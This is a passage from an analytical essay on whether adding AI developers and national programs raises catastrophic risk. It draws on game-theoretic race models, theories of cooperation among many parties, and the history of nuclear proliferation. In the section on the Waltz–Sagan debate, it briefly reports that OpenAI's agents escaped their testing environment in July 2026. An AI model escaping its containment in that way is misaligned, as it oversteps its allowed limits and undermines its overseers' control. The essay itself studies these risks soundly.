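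There is also some evidence that developers who are behind take more risks themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with human volunteers in two-player races. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) describe the game and reanalyze the data in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In each round, a player chooses safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize but may lose everything, and this risk grows with the share of rounds in which they chose unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but the analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. Pham and colleagues also ran the game with three to five language models as players and found no consistent effect of group size.

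In the experiment, a player who gambles and still loses faces no penalty for the gamble, so anyone far behind has little reason to be careful. A government program would probably suffer some consequences from a serious accident. Still, managers under pressure to justify their program's budget against much stronger foreign models have a motive to skip testing.

### What resources the entrant brings

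Models of the race differ on whether an extra developer divides up existing resources or adds new ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts with a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry. Each firm in the model splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms divide the same pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

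They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explains in an article by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region" with a different method, treating the decision to deploy as an investment whose timing the firm can choose.

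In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when the number of firms is above the critical size. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. South Korea's plan to pool its companies' efforts does something like this within one country, although the government's reason is performance.

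In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that every lab brings its own compute. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

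Gan then asks how large a reduction in danger a lab would demand in return for one more month of delay. For N labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The term Nr grows with the number of labs because each counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. The other term grows because there is one more rival from whom a fast lab can take the prize. (The share π shrinks as labs join, but not fast enough to offset this.)

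With Gan's parameters, when there are two labs, each demands a reduction of 5.0 percent a month and spends 11 percent of its compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three labs, these figures are 8.3, 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 10.6, 95 and 81 percent. A fifth lab adds no risk because the model reserves 5 percent of compute for safety, and four labs already spend the rest on capability research.

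These levels are illustrative, because Gan chose the parameters so that three labs reproduce a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent. Gan also assumes that the industry as a whole is equally dangerous at a given speed, however many labs it has. If each lab carries a fixed danger of its own, the pressure to hurry is strongest at three labs. It then eases, and labs can slow down as more join, because each has a smaller chance at a prize that makes up less of the total. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan computed, from one lab to five, because more labs are running dangerous systems.

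More developers can thus raise the risk in two ways, by making others hurry and by building dangerous systems themselves. A weak national program hardly makes others hurry. How much risk its own models add depends on how dangerous they are, and only models close to the frontier pose the loss-of-control risk that Gan has in mind. Gan also assumes identical labs, so an added lab is as capable as the existing ones, again unlike a typical national program.

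National programs fall between the two assumptions about resources. Money from the Korean and Japanese governments is mostly new to the industry, as in Gan's model. Chips are closer to a fixed pool in the short run, because if Nvidia is selling everything it can make, a processor that goes to a Japanese consortium does not go to an American company. But the Korean and Japanese orders are small beside those of the leading companies, so they can't divert many chips from them.

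### Entrants that go slowly

A new developer does not have to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a government project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve welfare in some environments. According to a UChicago Harris article, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more careful. The article names Switzerland as a country advancing a similar model.

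In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slower should cause its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the number of labs, N. If one lab slows down a little, the others also slow down only when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two labs, but the prize must be more than 3 times as large with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. A small slowdown by one lab is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there are more labs in the race.

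Greater restraint by a single lab helps more, though not by much. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A rule that held all three labs to the same limit would lower it to 6 percent.

Gan's calculation concerns an existing lab that slows down, whereas a new public project adds a developer. Other developers would become more careful only if they believed the project could win. Switzerland's Apertus is too far behind for that, and neither the Korean nor the Japanese program has safety as its stated goal. A cautious public project could therefore help in theory, but no existing national program seems well placed to do so.

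### When two rivals slow down together

More recent work asks when rivals would pace themselves without any outside authority. Fudenberg and Koh, whose model has two firms and a safety threshold that rises over time, find that the answer depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed at which safety advances, where a firm's top speed is 1. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

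- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Either could do better by abandoning a joint slowdown.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with a threshold that rises quickly.

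In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. It therefore races, even though the gain is only 1.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar dependence on expectations in their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

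Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. AI companies have unreleased internal models, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay L. A firm that breaks the pace can race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L(1 − g). With a delay of six months and g = ½, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. At low risk, pacing fails whatever the delay. In the middle range of risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk it can survive any delay. Evaluators inside the companies would shorten the delay, which supports Amodei's proposal for employee-like access. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between two countries, adds that countries closer in capability have less time to respond to a secret advance.

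This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who concluded that more information about capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose a level of safety only once, so news that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep watching and reacting to each other, so a firm gains little by openly speeding up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether states learn that they are close together or far apart. Publicizing a distant entrant's capabilities probably helps whether or not rivals can react to each other, since it shows the leaders that they don't need to hurry because of the entrant.

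Roussel and colleagues also model only two players, both states that could either race toward superintelligence or pause. They justify this by the immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, but add that more states might build significant capacity later. They expect a moratorium to be rational under fewer conditions if there are more players. However, they base this expectation on Armstrong and colleagues' work, so it is not independent evidence, and it shares that work's assumption that additional players resemble the existing ones.

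Roussel and colleagues' two-state results are relevant to a state that is behind. In their model, if a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. In their scenario of well-informed enemies with a winner-takes-all prize, the formulas imply that two equally capable states can sustain a joint pause once this multiple reaches about 1.6. If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader will pause whatever the other does once the multiple exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard will keep racing until it reaches about 3.6. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it, an outcome they call "subversion".

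The laggard's refusal to pause matters less the further behind it is. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent when the lead is 0.2, but only from 0.7 to 3 percent when the lead is 0.5. A leader considering a pause would therefore worry mainly about the closest follower.

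## Do more parties make an agreement harder to reach and keep?

The fourth premise of the simple argument is that an agreement among more parties is harder to reach, verify and keep. Economists and political scientists have debated this since the 1960s, mostly for agreements on tariffs, arms control and pollution. Their work gives the premise a good deal of support, but extra parties help in some kinds of agreement. The effect of adding parties depends on how the benefits of cooperation are spread and how quickly the parties notice a breach.

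### Why large groups struggle

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic account of why larger groups find it harder to cooperate. Olson considered goods, such as clean air, that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped provide them. A member who contributes bears the whole burden of doing so but gets only part of the benefit, and that part usually shrinks as the group grows. Members of large groups therefore tend to free-ride, meaning they enjoy the benefit but leave others to provide it.

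Olson thought that some groups larger than a handful could succeed. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) point out in *Interests, Power, Knowledge* that he described "intermediate" groups, in which no member gains enough to supply the good alone but everyone notices when someone stops contributing. Members of such a group can agree to cooperate by bargaining with each other.

Frontier safety has the features that worried Olson. Mengesha argues that the benefits of preparing for AI failures are spread over many people and organizations, while the burden falls on those who must slow development, deploy less widely or pay for standby capacity.

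Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes how the number of parties affects bargaining, detection and punishment. Bargaining gets harder because the parties have more interests to discover and reconcile, and each finds it harder to predict what the others will do. The number of relationships to manage also rises quickly, from one between two parties to 45 among ten. Only two governments had to find a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, whereas in 1914 the governments involved could hardly establish whose interests counted.

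Detection is harder partly because a larger group is more likely to include an unreliable member. This might be a government that cares little about the future, can't tell whether others are complying, or is too weak at home to carry out its commitments. An AI agreement would test a government's strength at home, since it would have to control developers it may not own.

With more parties, it is harder to punish a breach without harming those who complied. When two parties cooperate, either can respond to a breach by withdrawing its own cooperation, which hurts only the offender. Oye considers 20 prisoners who have all agreed to stay silent. If one confesses and another confesses in retaliation, the retaliation harms the 18 who kept their word. A pause in AI development has the same weakness, because states that respond to a breach by resuming development also end the pause for everyone who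 was complying.

Governments can reduce these problems with clear rules and collective enforcement. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan restricted exports of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union. Its list of prohibited goods defined what counted as a breach, so members had no reason to retaliate over anything else. A compute threshold or an agreed set of tests could similarly define what counts as a breach of an AI agreement.

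Governments can also cooperate in a smaller group. This usually makes agreement easier but reduces the gains, and it may harm outsiders, giving them a reason to undermine the group. Smaller groups also don't work for every problem. Two countries can lower tariffs for each other without anyone else, but a single supplier outside an embargo can defeat it by selling the target what it needs. An agreement to slow frontier AI development could fail in the same way if a capable developer stays out.

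### A repeated game

A simple game shows when adding parties makes cooperation harder to keep. In each round, each of n parties chooses whether to contribute to a common effort. A contributor gives up c = 1 and produces a total benefit of B = 1.5, which all n parties share equally, including the contributor. If any party fails to contribute, all contributions stop permanently from the next round. Each party's patience, δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A party with δ = 0 cares only about the current round, while one with δ close to 1 cares almost as much about the next.

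If everyone contributes, each party earns B − c = 0.5 per round, whatever the number of parties. A party that holds back saves the cost of 1 but loses its share, B/n, of the benefit it would have produced. It therefore gains c − B/n once and loses 0.5 in every later round. Contributing is the better choice if

δ ≥ (nc − B) / ((n − 1)B)

With two parties, the one-time gain from holding back is 0.25, and a patience of 0.33 is enough to sustain cooperation. With five, the gain is 0.7 and the required patience is 0.58. Adding parties makes cooperation harder here for the reason Olson gave, which is that each party gets back less of what it contributes. However large the group, though, the required patience never exceeds c/B, or 0.67.

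Equal division is a sensible assumption for a fixed sum of money, but not for protection from a catastrophe. Canada is no less safe because Japan is safe too. Suppose instead that each contribution is worth b = 0.75 to every party, however many there are. With two parties this is the same game as before, but the general condition is now

δ ≥ (c − b) / ((n − 1)b)

The required patience falls to 0.08 with five parties and 0.04 with ten, because a party still gains only 0.25 by holding back but loses the contributions of more partners when cooperation collapses.

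Slow detection can reverse this. If a breach stays hidden for T rounds, the offender collects its gain T times before cooperation ends, and the required patience rises to the T-th root of its earlier value. The last row of the table assumes detection takes one round with two parties, four rounds with five and nine with ten, as it might if inspectors could visit only one party at a time.

| Patience needed to sustain cooperation | Two parties | Five parties | Ten parties |
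|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit divided among the parties | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Full benefit to every party | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Full benefit to every party, slower detection | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Frontier safety is closer to the second and third rows than to the first, so much depends on whether verification can keep up with the number of developers. The game also makes every party equally important, but the leading states would be unlikely to abandon an agreement because a small program far behind them broke it, and they would gain little from that program's restraint.

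### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

Patience may not be enough to sustain cooperation if the parties can renegotiate after a breach. In the game, a single breach ends cooperation forever, but everyone would then be better off forgiving it and starting again. A party tempted to cheat can foresee this, so the threat of ending cooperation may not deter it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore asks how many countries can sustain full cooperation when they are free to renegotiate.

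In the strategy Barrett analyzes, a country that held back for one round must then contribute alone for one round, after which all the countries cooperate again. The punishment is credible only if the other countries prefer it to forgiving the offender immediately. During the punishment they benefit from the offender's contribution without making their own, but they give up a round of full cooperation, which is worth more when more countries cooperate.

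Let z be the number of countries that contribute. In Barrett's model, a country that contributes receives dz − c, and one that doesn't receives bz. Even if all countries are extremely patient, full cooperation among N of them survives renegotiation only if

N ≤ (b + c) / d

With b = d = 3 and c = 4, a self-enforcing treaty can hold at most two countries to full cooperation. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, it can hold as many as 150, but each country then gives up 149 to receive 150. Barrett concludes that such a treaty can hold nearly all the world's countries to full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

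In the repeated game above, Barrett's condition allows three parties when they divide the benefit and only two when each receives it in full. In the second version, extra parties lower the patience needed to cooperate, but they also make it more tempting to forgive an offender, so cooperation becomes fragile with fewer parties. The same could happen with a pause on frontier development, because members who believed it was preventing a catastrophe would be reluctant to suspend it to punish one offender.

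Barrett's model assumes identical countries, and its result concerns full cooperation by all of them. The result does not rule out partial cooperation or penalties that hurt only the offender, such as losing trade or access to chips.

### Cooperation through a small core

Many large groups do cooperate, often because a few members contribute most of the effort. Hasenclever and colleagues describe Russell Hardin's refinement of Olson's theory, in which group size matters less than k, the smallest number of members who would gain by cooperating even if nobody else joined them. In the version of the repeated game where every party gets the full benefit, two contributors each get back 1.5 after putting in 1, so k is two, even if a hundred others contribute nothing. When ten parties divide the benefit, k is seven.

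Inequality among members lowers k, the number needed to make cooperation worthwhile, because large members gain more from the common good. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Duncan Snidal used this reasoning in 1985 to explain why the United States, Japan and Germany kept cooperating after American dominance of the world economy had declined. Each knew the arrangement might collapse if it left, so none could expect to free-ride on the other two.

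*Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) examines how the institutions created after 1945 worked with many members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the International Monetary Fund set conditions for membership that poorer and weaker states could hope to meet. Within these institutions, a few major powers decided much of the content of agreements, and the others joined on those terms. Smaller states had more say in later negotiations, often through coalitions. In the trade talks that began in 1986, for example, Australia and other agricultural exporters bargained together as the Cairns Group.

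A small group of countries that starts an agreement may eventually need the countries outside it. Kahler notes that by 1989 only fourteen developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and sees this as a real threat to the treaty. Rich countries could start the phase-out among themselves, but growing production elsewhere could have undone much of it.

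States' AI capabilities are very unequal, which favors cooperation through a small core group. The two or three states within a year of the frontier could agree on limits without waiting for every other state that has a model.

Having few parties does not guarantee agreement. The United States and China are only two parties, and they have not agreed to limit frontier development. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, argues that having few frontier labs helps enforcement because breaches are easier to see and the labs will almost certainly deal with each other again. But the labs still have to negotiate and verify each deal.

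### When more states make rivalry matter less

States may also care about who gains more from an agreement. Realists, international relations scholars who emphasize power and insecurity, argue that a government can reject a deal that benefits it because a rival would benefit more and might later use the advantage against it. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) concludes that this concern is a serious obstacle between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors.

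For example, suppose states A and B can exchange methods for testing AI models. The exchange is worth 4 to A, 6 to B and nothing to anyone else. In the worst case for cooperation, A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the other states.

- If A and B are the only states, A falls behind by 2 and refuses.
- If there is a third state, the others gain 3 on average. A comes out ahead by 1 and accepts.
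- If there are five states, the others gain 1.5 on average, and A comes out ahead by 2.5.

B still gains more than A, but B is now only one of several competitors, and A has moved ahead of the others. Refusing a deal also now hurts A more, because other states can make deals among themselves and overtake it.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replies that the effect of adding states depends on how states compare their gains and where the new states come from. Concerns about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation if states compare percentage gains and the new states form when existing ones break up. The second condition doesn't describe national AI programs well, since South Korea's program, for example, did not split off from an American or Chinese one.

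A more serious problem for AI safety is that outsiders get nothing from the exchange in the example. According to a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's model has only two states cooperating, and its conclusion fails for public goods among many states. The summary cites a master's dissertation, so it carries little authority, but simple arithmetic supports the objection. If A gives up 1 to make a contribution worth 0.75 to every state, including A, it falls behind each of the others by 1, whether there is one other state or fifty.

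Snidal's result is therefore encouraging for exchanges whose benefits members can keep from outsiders, such as joint testing or early access to research. It is much less encouraging for a slowdown, because a state that holds back makes everyone safer but loses ground to every developer that does not.

It also matters which states count as competitors. Hasenclever and colleagues report the realist Joseph Grieco's view that relative gains cause little concern when the gap in power is too large for any deal to change the ranking. Switzerland's model is unlikely to make Washington less worried about a Chinese advantage. South Korea might if it could compete at the frontier, so in this one respect a strong entrant could make an exchange between the United States and China easier.

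### Common standards and restraint

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, separates the problem of bargaining over the terms of any agreement from the later problem of enforcing them. Patience helps with enforcement, as in the repeated game, but Fearon points out that it can also prolong the bargaining, because a state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones.

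Agreeing on a common standard is mainly a bargaining problem. Suppose states disagree about which test for dangerous cyber abilities to use, but all would rather share a test than use different ones. Once they have chosen one, no state gains by switching alone, because the others would no longer accept its results. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, whose argument Hasenclever and colleagues summarize, saw the same pattern in international rules for radio frequencies. Governments all wanted to avoid interference but disagreed about how to divide the spectrum. The more powerful ones could get their way by deciding who took part, moving first, or using threats and promises.

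A standard is harder to choose when more parties have preferences to reconcile, but it can be easier to keep because a test that twenty countries accept is more useful to a new member than one that only two accept.

Restraint is different because each party may gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. A developer that keeps working during a pause could win the market or gain a military advantage. A treaty therefore needs ways to detect and deter breaches. Slow detection or unwillingness to punish breaches can undermine it long after the parties have agreed on the terms.

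States may have reason to break some rules in an AI agreement but not others. States that adopt a common test gain nothing by using an incompatible one, but they might gain by running the common test carelessly or hiding a bad result. Rules about which test to use therefore need less policing than a duty to delay a model that fails.

### Weakest member, total effort and best effort

The effect of adding parties also depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases where the outcome depends on the smallest contribution, the sum of all contributions, or the largest one, and Barrett later applied these distinctions to global problems. A dike around an island is only as good as its lowest section. Emissions cuts add up across countries. One successful vaccine project can supply a design for everyone.

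When an agreement succeeds only if every party complies, its chance of success falls quickly as parties are added. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is 90 percent with two parties and 60 percent with ten. To reach 90 percent with ten parties, each would need about a 99 percent chance of complying. But if the same shocks led all ten to break the agreement together, rather than independently, the chance that all comply could be as high as 95 percent.

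Whether an agreement holds can depend more on which parties join than on how many. If the chance that every party complies is 90 percent, adding eight parties that are each 99 percent likely to comply lowers it to 83 percent, while adding just one that is 70 percent likely to comply lowers it to 63 percent.

Limits on frontier development belong mostly in this category, because one capable holdout can defeat them. Only states close behind the leaders are capable enough to do so. If two or three such states each have a 95 percent chance of complying, a limit holds 86 to 90 percent of the time, even if thirty other states have national models.

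Besides the number of parties, uncertainty about the danger is an obstacle to such limits. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When participants didn't know where the threshold was or how bad the consequences would be, cooperation collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty about which capabilities are too dangerous, and would even if there were only two of them.

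Evaluation norms combine two of these structures. Developing a good test depends on the best effort, since one skilled institute can create a test that everyone else can use. More states with capable researchers improve the odds, although each may wait for another to fund the work. Applying the tests depends more on the weakest member, so states well behind the frontier matter too. If one country fails to test a model that can help with serious cyberattacks, users anywhere may be able to exploit it, even if every other model has passed.

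Incident sharing depends mainly on total effort. Each report adds to what everyone knows about how AI systems fail, and the reports remain useful even if some states share none. When several developers' models have the same flaw, the best effort is enough, because one warning can alert them all. If each developer has an independent 20 percent chance of finding and reporting such a flaw, the chance of at least one warning is 36 percent with two developers and 89 percent with ten. But more developers also mean more systems that can fail, and each developer still bears the embarrassment of its own report while everyone else shares the benefit.

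## What does the history of nuclear proliferation show?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of what happens when more states acquire a dangerous technology, and of how a few governments kept most others from acquiring it. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared the number of nuclear powers would grow from four to ten by 1970, and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them.

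The spread has also slowed. Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts seven states that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. Kennedy had added the condition "unless we are successful", so the low number does not show that he misjudged how many states could build a bomb. The lesson for AI depends on why so few states did build one and whether the same causes apply now.

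### Caution or accidents

Some scholars doubted that more nuclear states would be a problem. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) expected there to be ten, twelve or eighteen someday, and argued that a slow increase could make war less likely. In his view, states are careless when they expect a war to do them little harm, as Britain and France were when they blundered into the Crimean War. Nuclear weapons make the possible damage so great that leaders draw back, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. A state that can retaliate after an attack also has less need to conquer territory for its security. Waltz thought new nuclear states would face the same incentives as the old ones.

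Waltz thought the number of great powers mattered. He preferred two to several, because with several it is less clear who threatens whom and who should respond. But he argued that getting the bomb would not by itself make a state a great power, since that status takes immense resources of many kinds, and that several small arsenals do not add up to a large one. Likewise, a state can have an AI model without being able to lead at the frontier.

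Scott Sagan replied that the organizations that handle nuclear weapons don't behave like a single rational state. They follow routines that may not suit a new situation, and they protect their own interests. Officers may favor a preventive war that their government would be wise to avoid. Systems with many closely linked parts also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a sentry in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors were heading for the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

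If this could happen in the United States, it could happen in a country with less money and experience. Waltz and Sagan disagree about this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where Sagan argues that new nuclear states lack adequate organizational controls over their weapons. Some of these states have also built their weapons in secret, which shields the programs from outside criticism.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 fits Waltz's view, but it is weak evidence against Sagan's. Even if each of nine states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic accident every year, there would be a 70 percent chance of forty years without one. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, called the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

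Sagan's argument applies to AI better than Waltz's. Waltz's depends on rivals being cautious because they fear devastating retaliation, which the owner of a mid-sized language model can't use it to threaten. Sagan's requires only that organizations work under pressure with complicated systems, as every AI program does. Inexperience may add to the risk, but OpenAI was already an experienced developer when its agents escaped their testing environment in July 2026.

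### Guarantees and domestic politics

Several states that could have built the bomb relied on American protection instead, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States also applied pressure. In the mid-1970s it pushed South Korea to give up its weapons program and persuaded France to cancel its sale to South Korea of a reprocessing plant, which would have extracted plutonium. The historian Francis Gavin calls such efforts, along with treaties and sanctions, "strategies of inhibition". Hal Brands, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), asks how much of the effect came from American promises and how much from American troops stationed in these countries.

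Security guarantees work only while governments believe them. The European Leadership Network (2026) wrote that many NATO states saw discussions of a European deterrent as logical, given their fears about Russia and declining American support. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American nonproliferation policy as a whole is becoming less effective. The AI counterpart of a security guarantee would be assured access to foreign models, and the June 2026 cut-off damaged confidence in that access.

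Other scholars focus on leaders and domestic politics. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) argues that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment for their political survival tend to avoid the bomb, because sanctions and lost investment would hurt the groups that keep them in power. Leaders of closed economies have less to lose. Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) traces the decision to seek the bomb to a rare kind of leader who fears a foreign enemy and is proud enough to believe that the nation can match it.

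Hymans later showed that states often fail to build the bomb even when they want it. All seven states that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years. Hymans attributes much of the later projects' poor record to leaders who interfered with their scientists and engineers. National AI programs can suffer from bad management too, as South Korea's quarrel over its selection rules suggests.

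However, the political interests that, in Solingen's argument, helped keep open economies such as South Korea and Japan from building nuclear weapons now favor building AI. Both governments present national models as a way to help exporters and industry.

### Civilian aid and the suppliers' group

The superpowers helped spread nuclear capability. In December 1953, President Dwight D. Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a program that supplied other countries with research reactors and training. The Soviet Union offered aid to its partners. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes research by Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller on how the two rivals abandoned secrecy and started sharing, then together created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and put safeguards on the assistance.

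Other suppliers soon joined them. Gheorghe argues that more suppliers make proliferation easier because they compete for market share, and a buyer can play them off against each other. With ten suppliers, for example, a buyer could seek bids from 210 different groups of four. Competition gets the buyer a lower price, better equipment and, most dangerously, looser terms of use.

India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its nuclear test of May 1974. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States its heavy water, for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines, published in 1978, require safeguards on exports and urge restraint in selling plants that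 enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Gheorghe credits the great powers with restraining competition among suppliers, and expects them to be most effective when there is one great power and least effective when there are several.

Scholars disagree about how much civilian nuclear aid contributed to proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann found that states that received more aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear power programs have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programs attract foreign scrutiny and give the state more to lose from sanctions.

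Civilian programs did leave many states with latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built one. Gheorghe calls a state a "hedger" if it deliberately keeps this option open, which requires at least a pilot plant for enrichment or reprocessing. About thirty countries, including Japan, have had such plants, so the count of nine nuclear-armed states understates how far the capability spread. Mattiacci and Jones found that latency makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that latency can also be useful by itself, because rivals know that pushing the state too far may lead it to build weapons. He also argues that latency may provoke a preventive attack.

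### Did the treaty make a difference?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five to negotiate toward disarmament. Many states thought the treaty unfair. Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

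Safeguards work mainly by accounting. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. They use cameras and seals to check that nobody moves material between visits. They aim to notice in time if enough for a bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means eight kilograms. After inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a program before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives them access to more places and information. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only member to withdraw, tested its first bomb after leaving.

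This record doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because states chose whether to join. A state that never wanted the bomb loses little by signing, so members might have gone without it anyway. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among members, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

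Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances. They matched members with nonmembers that had a similar likelihood of ratifying and were alike in other respects, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65 percent for nonmembers and 1.14 percent for members.

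That is the best statistical evidence that the treaty mattered, but matching can only correct for what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants the bomb tries to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Any study of this kind is also limited because few countries have acquired nuclear weapons and the dates of secret programs are uncertain.

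The estimate doesn't separate the effect of the treaty's legal promise from the effects of what developed around it. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear non proliferation treaty*, Robert Einhorn lists a norm against proliferation, export controls, monitoring and the threat of sanctions. We should not expect a similar effect from an AI treaty that lacked most of these.

### Two rivals and a shared rule

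Scholars had usually described the NPT either as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on the rest. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined these explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Their argument has four steps:

- Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one where they and their neighbors all have the bomb. They will abstain if they expect others to abstain.
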